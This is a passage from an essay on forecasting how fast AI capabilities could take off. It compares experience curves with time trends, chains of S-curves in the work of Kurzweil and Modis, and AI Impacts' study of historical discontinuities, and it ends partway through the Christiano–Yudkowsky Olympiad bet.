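A bound on takeoff is about time rather than cost, but the same model can supply one. The forecaster picks a target, such as a tenfold fall in cost, and finds the date by which there is still only a 10% chance that cost has fallen that far. Here are the results for three technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates:

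| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Central time to a tenfold fall | 90% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | 23 years | 12 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 4.6 years | 3.2 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |

Thousands of hindcasts support the method, but the bound for solar modules is ten times the bound for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile, so a fast-moving technology like AI would probably have a wide range around its trend.

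### Why the two rules are hard to separate

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used the same approach to compare experience curves with time trends for 51 technologies, again mostly using six years of data to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The experience curves were only slightly more accurate. When one method forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

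Sahal had explained why in 1979. Putting steady exponential growth in cumulative production, $X = X_0e^{gt}$, into the experience curve gives

$$C = C_1X_0^{-b}\,e^{-bgt}$$

This is the familiar time trend with $m = bg$. Conversely, if cost falls at rate $m$ for reasons unrelated to production, and cumulative production happens to grow at rate $g$, then plotting cost against cumulative production gives a perfect experience curve with $b = m/g$. A product whose cost falls at 10% a year while cumulative production grows at 30% will show a learning rate of 21%, even if making more of it does nothing to reduce its cost.

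The data follow Sahal's result closely. In this table, $m$ and $g$ come from separate time series, and Lafond and colleagues estimated $b$ by comparing yearly changes in cost with yearly changes in cumulative production.

| Product | $m$ per year | $g$ per year | $m/g$ | Estimated $b$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
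| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |

Across all 51 technologies, the learning rates run from 5% for wind turbines to 86% for cars, with a median of about 34%. The highest figures are unreliable because cumulative production grew so slowly, by less than 3% a year for cars and less than 1% for milk, that even slow progress looks like a large gain per doubling of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each product the world had made before its record began, and this correction matters most for slow-growing products.

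Cumulative production grows smoothly even when annual output fluctuates, because one year's output is a small part of the total. If annual production grows by 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the growth rate of annual production. More data of the same kind would therefore do little to tell the rules apart.

### When production surges

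The time trend and the experience curve give different forecasts when production surges. If a product has $b = 0.33$ and its cumulative production has grown at a rate of 0.10 a year, its cost has fallen by about 3.3% a year. If the growth rate then jumps tenfold to 1.0, cumulative production multiplies by 2.7 every year. After five years at that rate, cost would be 15% lower under the time trend and 81% lower under the experience curve.

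A single tenfold jump in annual output would do much less. At the old growth rate, cumulative production was about ten times annual output, so the jump would double the total in the first year, then raise it by 50% in the second and 33% in the third. After five years, cost would be about 45% lower on the experience curve, and its decline would be slowing. Production has to keep growing at the faster rate for cost to keep falling as quickly.

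A surge in growth, which is when the experience curve's forecast differs most from the time trend's, also makes that forecast much less certain, even if the curve is exactly right. The forecaster estimated $b$ from years of slow growth, and applying it to much faster growth magnifies any error. In the formula that Lafond and colleagues derived, the variance from estimating $b$ rises with the square of the growth rate, so a tenfold jump in growth multiplies it by a hundred. With twenty past yearly changes and a volatility of 7%, which is typical of their products, the forecast of an 81% fall has a 95% range from 8% to 96%.

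A forecaster using an experience curve must also predict the surge in production. In all their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues used the production figures that actually followed, which a real forecaster would not have. Production can be harder to predict than cost. Farmer and Lafond extended the historical growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 its share was at most 5%, even under the more generous way of counting. In the 2025 review chapter *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond notes that a study of whether the spread of technologies can be predicted is still in progress.

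### The wartime test

An experience curve can fit the data well without showing that production lowers cost. Cheaper products also sell more, so falling cost may be driving production. Nordhaus showed that this can badly distort estimates of the learning rate. Suppose the true learning rate is 7%, but cost also falls by 3% a year regardless of production. Suppose also that demand grows by 10% a year, and that every 1% fall in price adds another 1% to sales. Plotting cost against cumulative production will then give a learning rate of 19%, nearly three times the true one.

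To separate the effect of production on cost from a trend over time, researchers need a period when production grew unevenly and for reasons that had little to do with cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production during the Second World War, when the needs of the battlefield determined what the government ordered. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production soared, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not simply rise in step with time.

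Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The working hours needed per car kept falling after the peak, which counts against economies of scale as the explanation. A time trend would also predict this continued fall, but an experience curve, unlike a time trend, predicts that costs fell faster in the months when experience was building up faster.

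Lafond and colleagues looked for this across three sets of data, estimating

$$\Delta \ln C = -a - b\,\Delta \ln X$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from one period to the next, and $a$ is the fall in cost that happens regardless of how much the factory makes. The first set has 152 monthly series on the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has early and late unit costs for 523 products, some of them from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third consists of ten price indices for military contracts, seven of which went into the main estimate.

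| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% |

The time trend accounts for the rest of each decline. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that experience and outside progress mattered in roughly similar proportions. Experience curves therefore seem to capture a real effect, but a forecaster who ignores the time trend will overstate it. In the two sets that measure cost or price, leaving out the trend makes the exponent $b$ nearly 80% too large.

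The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When the equation includes both experience and the trend, neither is statistically significant, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the military has its own trend. Earlier studies of single products also give reasons to doubt that effect. Thompson found that in Liberty shipbuilding, new equipment explained much of what others had credited to learning, and Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped improving when production slowed. Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's finding doesn't hold across their larger sample.

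The time trend is also hard to interpret. In the labour data it amounts to 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year. Only five of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies fell in cost that fast, so the trend probably includes more than ordinary background progress. It may also reflect other effects of the war, such as new machinery, military research and lessons from other factories. If so, some of the progress attributed to the time trend would not have happened without the surge, and the experience share understates the surge's total effect.

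If the even split is taken at face value, experience accounts for half of the usual decline in cost. The surge described earlier, a tenfold increase in production growth, would speed up that half tenfold and leave the other half unchanged, so cost would fall 5.5 times as fast as before. After five years it would be 60% lower, compared with 15% under the time trend and 81% under the experience curve. The shares from the three wartime datasets give speed-ups of 4.6 to 7 times. If AI resembled wartime munitions, a takeoff forecast that extended the old yearly trend would be much too slow.

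### What the cost records leave out

All of these studies used whatever data was available, and much of it came from earlier research on experience curves. The data for many of the chemicals come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They judged improvement from the complete record, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. Their error ranges therefore apply to technologies that keep improving, and are little help in estimating the chance that a promising one stalls.

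Missing data on fast-improving technologies is a bigger problem for estimating a minimum takeoff time than missing data on slow ones. Lafond and colleagues left DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, out of the experience-curve test because they had no production figures for it. Only five of the 53 technologies became cheaper by more than about 12% a year, and four of those were computer hardware or electronic components, so there are few examples from which to judge how fast a technology like AI could improve.

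Cost is also an imperfect proxy for capability. The studies track the price of one unit of a product, such as a tonne of ethylene or a television set, and mostly miss improvements in quality. An experience curve could describe the falling cost of having AI translate a page, because AI can already do that. It can't predict when AI will first manage a task it can't do today, because there is no earlier cost to extrapolate. This limits the curve's use for modelling capability takeoff. It is more useful under Davidson's definition, because falling costs can make it profitable to hand AI a task it can already do.

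Cumulative production can also be a poor measure of experience. Funk and Magee, whose work Lafond and colleagues discuss, found that technologies can improve substantially before anyone produces them commercially. Cumulative production is close to zero throughout that period, so an experience curve can't explain the improvement. The same problem would arise with an AI model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

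Some costs also have floors. Farmer and Lafond point out that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and that the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if everything else became free, the electricity would cost only about 60% less. If the other 60% followed an experience curve with a learning rate of 20%, the first doubling of production would reduce the total cost by 12%, but ten doublings would reduce it by only 54%, compared with 89% for a product without a floor. Early data from such a product would look like a slightly shallow experience curve, and a forecaster who extended it would greatly overestimate how far the cost would fall.

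Rates can change for other reasons too. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks like this in their data. They didn't model the breaks, but their error ranges include the effects because their hindcasts included the periods when the breaks occurred. The ranges therefore account for breaks about as large and as frequent as those in the sample, but not for a change unlike any in the sample, such as a technology that starts to do the research that improves it.

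Breaks in a trend can also speed up progress. Farmer and Lafond note that over very long periods computers have improved faster than exponentially, which suggests that a fixed yearly rate of improvement, as in Moore's law, may hold for only about fifty years at a time.

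## Chains of S-curves in computing and in the history of technology

Computers have improved for more than a century through a series of technologies. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each improved for a while, and a better technology replaced each of the first three. The limit of one technology can therefore be a poor guide to the limit of its field. A bound on AI takeoff based on the limits of today's methods would fail if a better method arrived in time.

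### How S-curves add up

Suppose that each generation of a technology follows a logistic curve, that each ceiling is $c$ times the last, and that generations arrive $D$ years apart. If generation $n$ is halfway to its ceiling at time $nD$, the total is

$$P(t) = \sum_n \frac{c^n}{1+e^{-k(t-nD)}}$$

After $D$ years, each generation is where the one before it used to be, but with a ceiling $c$ times as high. So $P(t+D) = c\,P(t)$, and the total grows at an average rate of

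$$g = \frac{\ln c}{D}$$

This works only if $k$ is greater than $g$. A new generation starts from almost nothing, so it has to grow faster than the field as a whole to overtake its predecessor.

With $c = 10$ and $D = 10$ years, $g$ is 0.23, or about 23% a year compounded continuously. Every generation flattens out, yet the total keeps growing, with a ripple as each newcomer takes off. (S-curves can also combine by multiplying, which matters in the dispute over AI task length.)

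Shortening the gap between generations from 10 years to 5 doubles the growth rate. Raising the improvement per generation from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 has the same effect, because the rate depends on the logarithm of that factor. If the gaps keep shrinking, growth accelerates. When the first gap is 10 years and each later one is 20% shorter, infinitely many generations fit into 50 years. If each gap is 20% longer instead, the growth rate keeps falling, but performance still rises without limit.

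A forecaster can measure $c$ and $D$ for past generations, but the next values belong to a technology that nobody has built yet. Nothing in the formula implies that they will resemble the old ones.

### Kurzweil's shrinking gaps

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per \$1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He accepted that each technology in the chain follows an S-curve, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he thought a sixth technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, would then take over, as new technologies had done at least four times before.

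His explanation for the acceleration is feedback. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and spending on computing also grows. If knowledge $W$ increases in proportion to computing power times spending, and spending grows at rate $n$, then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = a\,e^{nt}\,W \quad\Rightarrow\quad W \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{n}e^{nt}\right)$$

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's algebra contains an error at this step, but the formula he fitted to the machines has this form. Growth stays finite at every date, and by "singularity" he means change so fast that unaided humans can't follow it.

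Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs $2\times10^{16}$ calculations a second, which gave him dates that can be checked:

| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches one brain | 2010 | Tianhe-2, in China, did so in 2013 |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Transistor counts were still rising in the 2020s |
| \$1,000 of computing matches one brain | 2023 | About fifty times short |
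| \$1,000 of computing matches all human brains | 2049 | Not yet due |

The third outcome is a rough estimate based on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released at \$1,599 in late 2022. It can perform about 660 trillion low-precision operations a second, or $4\times10^{14}$ per \$1,000. Kurzweil's formula reaches that level in 2018, so the hardware was only about four years late. But in the formula, the doubling time also shrinks from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 in 2023. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, the card implies an average doubling time of 1.3 years, which would be longer if higher-precision operations were counted instead. Computing performance per dollar therefore grew quickly for two decades, as Kurzweil expected, but its growth rate didn't increase.

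The hardware record doesn't measure ability. Kurzweil himself called enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. The record therefore can't settle his better-known predictions, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that the singularity will follow by 2045.

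### Modis's lengthening gaps

Kurzweil also argued more broadly that major milestones in the history of life and technology have been arriving ever closer together. A central graph in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* used data collected by Theodore Modis, whose energy forecasts appeared earlier, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same data.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) grouped 302 entries from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, which makes change inversely proportional to that time. The milestone that includes the car and radio came 50 years before the one that includes the transistor and DNA, which came 45 years before the Internet, so by this measure change was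 still speeding up slightly.

Modis fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to these changes. The two fits give very different dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit predicts milestones every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, while the logistic fit has change peaking in the 1990s. Modis preferred the logistic, but admitted that its slightly better fit was a weak argument. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes Kurzweil's version of the curve as a hyperbola.

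Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis pointed out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the early milestones implied by the exponential had not appeared. This is good evidence against that exponential. The logistic has a problem too, because in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) Modis counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and it arrived at least eight years before the logistic date. He was using a new list of 14 milestones, so the comparison isn't exact. But he had dated the Internet milestone to 1995, so the gap between it and AI is at most 30 years. The previous gap was 45 years, so by his formula change was still accelerating.

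Whether AI counts as a milestone is a matter of judgement, as is every other entry. Modis acknowledged that he had supplied the dates for one timeline himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third source was a biology professor's class assignment. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list. He also noted that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone could make milestones seem to crowd together. There are so few points near the present that adding or removing one can change which curve fits better.

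### Modis's fourteenfold limit

Modis argued that although a new S-curve can follow an old one, the chain they form sits inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens. He tried to estimate how much growth remains before the larger curve flattens. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start exceeds it by a fraction $p/(1-p)$. At 13% of the ceiling the excess is 15%, which Modis considered enough to tell the curves apart. He concluded from US oil production, microprocessors and world population that a trend starts to transform society at between 7% and 13% of its ceiling, which would leave room for at most fourteenfold growth.

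This gives a reliable bound on AI only if the forecaster already knows the ceiling, because the 7% point can't be located without it. A trend that still looks exponential could be at a thousandth of its ceiling. Two of Modis's own forecasts were too low. In 2012, when Intel's largest microprocessor had about 3 billion transistors, he allowed for less than an eightfold further increase. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population for about a decade, but it was well over half by 2022.

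In Modis's nested curves, generations last longest in the middle of the larger curve and are brief at both ends, so shorter gaps between generations can mean that a technology is nearing its ceiling. If a generation lasts 41% as long as the longest one, the field could be at either 20% or 80% of its ceiling. Kurzweil takes shortening gaps as a sign of acceleration, but Modis saw the lifetimes of Windows versions shrink after Windows XP and inferred that the technology was 69% to 80% exhausted. If AI generations start arriving faster, a forecaster can't tell from the gaps alone whether progress is accelerating or nearing its limit.

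### Steps instead of S-curves

Both forecasters assume that each link in the chain is an S-curve. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, using 25 technologies for lighting, computer memory, displays, printing, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as the resolution of a monitor. They then withheld the last five years of data from several models and compared the models' forecasts with what happened.

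The median error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.45 for an exponential curve, 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.24 when assuming no improvement. The researchers' own model, in which performance stays flat and then jumps, had the lowest error, 0.20. Adding information such as a technology's age and its number of rivals reduced the jump model's error to 0.13 but increased the logistic curve's to 0.31.

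The jump model is an irregular version of the chain formula. Its growth rate is the average logarithm of a step divided by the average wait, which is $\ln(c)/D$ again:

| Technology | Average step | Average wait (years) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lighting | 1.1 times | 19.7 | 1% |
| LED lighting | 1.4 times | 3.6 | 9% |
| Optical storage | 3.6 times | 10.8 | 12% |
| Liquid-crystal displays | 1.6 times | 3.3 | 15% |
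| Magnetic storage | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 28% |
| Wireless data transfer | 6.2 times | 2.7 | 68% |

LED lighting and magnetic storage advanced in steps of about the same size, but magnetic storage improved three times as fast because its steps came more often. Sood and colleagues also found that growth rates tended to rise with calendar time, which gives Kurzweil some support.

A five-year test can't rule out an S-curve that lasts fifty years, and some of the flat stretches may reflect when companies chose to release products. Still, the results make it risky to treat a pause as a limit. LED lighting typically went more than three years without improving, then improved by 40%. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve during one of those pauses could easily have concluded that the technology had reached its limit.

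### A chain that stopped

Chains can also end. Robert Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, described technological progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. A breakthrough opens a new area for research, which brings large gains at first and then smaller ones, and progress slows until somebody overcomes the next barrier. Ayres thought experts could often foresee the opportunities, but that the timing of breakthroughs was very hard to predict.

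The official air-speed record followed this pattern for seventy years. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first record in 1906, at 41 km/h. Propeller planes raised it to 755 km/h in 1939, close to their limit, before jets took over. In 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance jet reached 3,530 km/h. From 1906 to 1976 the record grew by an average of 6.4% a year, across the change from propellers to jets. The SR-71 still holds the record. Another fifty years of growth at the earlier rate would have brought it to about 85,000 km/h by 2026, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

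Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. But faster aircraft needed expensive materials and a lot of fuel, and few customers had a use for them. In 1971, Pry's committee had warned against imagined limits such as the speed of sound. By 1976, a forecaster who took that advice and extended the chain would have been wrong by a factor of 24.

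Modis similarly expected progress in computing to stop because people would no longer want more of it. AI developers' demand for computing power has so far grown instead. This makes a stop like the SR-71's less likely for now, but it doesn't guarantee that a new method will arrive when the current one reaches its limits.

### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied a chain of S-curves to AI itself. Their main data are yearly cumulative counts of "famous" AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research:

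| Wave | Year of fastest growth | Systems added by the end of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 |

They project that the third wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. As a check, they fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2008 and 2023. The fitted curve also grows fastest in 2024.

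The earlier waves are a poor guide to the next one. The second wave was 4 times the size of the first and came 36 years later, which gives a growth rate of 4% a year under the chain formula. The third was 26 times the size of the second and came 31 years later, which gives 10% a year. A fourth wave could have almost any size or date. The projected decline doesn't include one, although Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third wave ends.

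The three curves fit the past data almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9996, compared with 0.945 for an exponential. But they have ten adjustable parameters between them, cumulative counts are smooth by nature, and the study didn't run a hindcast. The data also end in 2023, before the projected peak. On the fitted curve, the third wave was only 42% complete at that point, so its ceiling is extrapolated from growth that had not yet begun to slow.

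The ceiling also changes when the same systems are split into groups. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* includes separate fits for systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them. For 2023, the three fits add up to about 770 systems, the same as the fit to the total. For 2040, they add up to about 1,250, while the fit to the total gives about 1,700. All three groups pass their fastest growth by the end of 2022, well over a year before the total does.

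By late 2026, AI systems could do much longer and harder work than those of 2024, and they were still improving quickly. This progress doesn't suggest that the wave is fading, but it doesn't refute the forecast about the number of systems either, because a logistic curve slows very gradually after its midpoint. On the fitted curve, new systems would still be appearing at more than 90% of the peak rate in late 2026, and the rate wouldn't halve until 2032.

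Counts are a weak proxy for ability. A chess program from the 1990s and a model that can do much of a programmer's job each add one to the total. Recent systems also get attention, and therefore fame, more easily. The number of papers depends on how many researchers there are, whether their employers let them publish and, increasingly, how much of the writing AI does. The fits for individual fields put the fastest growth in language-processing papers in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, which shows how far counts and ability can diverge. If developers concentrate their money on fewer and stronger systems, the count of new systems could likewise peak years before AI's abilities do.

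## Past breakthroughs: which ones did earlier trends predict?

A breakthrough can put a field centuries ahead of its trend in a single step. If such steps are common, a minimum takeoff time based on past rates of progress is unreliable, because one discovery could make takeoff faster than that minimum. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, examined how often such steps happen and what causes them.

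### Measuring a jump in years

The investigation measures a jump by how early the progress arrived. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure had been growing exponentially at rate $r$, from $y_0$ at time $t_0$ to $y_1$ at time $t_1$, the jump is

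$$J = \frac{\ln(y_1/y_0)}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

The old rate depends partly on judgement, because a researcher decided for each new record whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential and in which year the current trend began. After a sudden acceleration, the researchers usually kept the old rate for one more record before starting a new trend.

They collected around ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, acquaintances, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For some of these, they looked for measures with historical data, favouring those that seemed likely to contain a jump. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

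AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than 10 years in those trends, of which 39 exceeded 100 years. Many came from sparse or noisy data, where a forecaster should not have been confident about the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if it clearly departed from an established trend. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those exceeded 100 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that caused the 14 large robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. Katja Grace, who led the work, expects the data to contain many small errors but would be surprised if corrections changed the list by more than three entries.

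### Three jumps and a celebrated drug

The table shows what a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have predicted in three of these cases.

| Measure | Previous record | Earlier rate | Trend forecast | Actual | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) | 1.85 in 1942 | 0.11% a year | 1.86 in 1945 | 4,500 | 6,800 years |
| Ship tonnage | 3,853 in 1855 | 0.43% a year | 3,900 in 1858 | 22,990 | 416 years |
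| Highest superconducting temperature | 35 K in 1986 | 0.41 K a year | 35.4 K in 1987 | 93 K | 140 years |

The cost forecasts tested across industries were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years. The three forecasts for the breakthroughs in this section were too low by factors of about 2,400, 5.9 and 2.6, even though none extended more than three years ahead.

Before nuclear weapons, explosives took more than a thousand years to improve from gunpowder, which had about half the strength of TNT, to 1.85 times the strength of TNT. At that rate, they would have reached 4,500 times in about the year 8750. That trend rests on just two points, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that under other reasonable trends the improvement would still have taken more than 3,000 years. All the earlier explosives released chemical energy, and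 nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram. The earlier trend contained no information about that gap, but physicists knew about it by the early 1940s, so a forecaster who followed their work could have expected a leap. The United States then spent about \$23 billion, in 2018 dollars, to achieve it.

The Great Eastern's size had more ordinary causes. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, built it of iron, which allowed much larger hulls than wood, and chose to make it far bigger than any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its holds and eventually sold it to a company that used it to lay cable.

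This jump almost disappears when measured against a hyperbola, but the hyperbola predicted later tonnage badly. The warships' tonnage had been growing faster than exponentially, and the hyperbola, which reaches infinity in about 1869, fits that growth well. The Great Eastern was launched in 1858, so it was only 11 years early by this curve, the most that any ship launched that year could have been. In 1876, the navy's record was 8,946 tons, about two-fifths of the Great Eastern's tonnage.

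Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose slowly, from 4 K in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K. A forecaster who took 30 K as the ceiling of an S-curve would have concluded that progress was nearly over. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at 35 K in a ceramic, a kind of material few had expected to superconduct, and a related compound reached 93 K the next year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts later progress at 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the old rate. As in the chains of S-curves, a new class of technology had replaced one that was near its limit.

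Penicillin, by contrast, caused no jump in US syphilis deaths, the measure the group expected it to transform. A forecaster extending the earlier decline would never have been more than ten years behind. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Grace explains that doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", and that penicillin seems to have worked little better on patients who took it. Its main advantage was being far less unpleasant. That might show up as a jump in the total burden of treatment, including suffering, but nobody has a record of that burden.

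### How the choice of measure decides the answer

Nuclear weapons were a sharp break from the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but may not have been one in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about \$10,500 a ton in 1920. The Mark 3 atomic bomb, the design that the United States used against Nagasaki, cost about \$16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or \$111,000 if the cost of the development project is spread over the early bombs. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers only the explosive and the others cover whole bombs. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper per unit of explosive power than earlier explosives.

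Judging the atomic bomb by cost would have missed most of its importance, because it let one aircraft do the work of thousands. Cost matters more for other purposes. Nuclear power stations use the same dense source of energy, but they don't seem to have caused a major jump, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion started by Paul Christiano.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, is an even sharper example. Ships took more than a week to carry a message between New York and London. For a 140-character message, the cable was equivalent to more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and at that rate a message longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

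Some kinds of measure jump much more than others. AI Impacts distinguishes measures of a feature, such as the size of a ship, from measures close to an activity's overall purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 3 |
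| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

This is mildly reassuring about capability takeoff, because Davidson's broad measure of it is closer to performance than to a feature. But six trends is a very small sample. Even if 39% of performance trends contained a jump of over 100 years, about one in twenty samples of that size would include no such jump.

### Weaker versions and hidden thresholds

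Christiano thinks a big jump needs special conditions, because developers usually build and sell a weaker version as soon as it's useful. He accepts that nuclear weapons met those conditions. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* describes the case for a jump there as "much stronger than any other technology", because there are few energy sources and none between chemical and nuclear, and because a chain reaction leaves little room for a weaker bomb.

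Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a fast takeoff, doubts that a smooth curve helps much in predicting when the important effects will come. According to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI*, a page on the website of his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, straight lines on graphs often continue for another year or two, but it is hard to know what will happen when the line reaches a given height. For instance, perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, improves smoothly, but nobody could have calculated in advance which perplexity would correspond to which standard of chess.

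Yudkowsky has also compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy is about a single pile of uranium going from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material, not about the leap in the power of bombs. If each fission triggers 0.99 more on average, one fission leads to about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. If that average rises smoothly by about 2%, to 1.01, the reaction grows instead, and the thousandth generation alone contains about 21,000 fissions.

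The range needed to fly across the Atlantic was one such threshold. In 1909 the fastest ship crossed at 26 knots, and the record had been rising by about 0.2 knots a year. Aeroplanes were also getting steadily faster, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross without stopping. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace thinks that years of ordinary improvement in aircraft speed had entered the record all at once.

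This supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress can produce abrupt effects. Anyone who tracked the range of aircraft and knew the width of the ocean could have predicted the jump, and Grace says much the same about the intercontinental missile. Weaker aeroplanes had existed for sixteen years, as Christiano would expect, but they didn't improve the Atlantic record. AI forecasters can often track the equivalent of range, but they don't know what threshold it must reach to produce an abrupt effect.

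Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AI's own record. In a 2021 conversation that included Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano asked him to picture the quality of chess programs over time and say whether neural networks made a visible difference. AI Impacts' data on chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 show no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Its data on AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, show no such jump either, though the earlier trend there covered only two years.

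### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one concrete prediction to disagree about, which was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the next four International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs). At each IMO, the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days, and about the top 8% win gold. Christiano recorded both forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, giving his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

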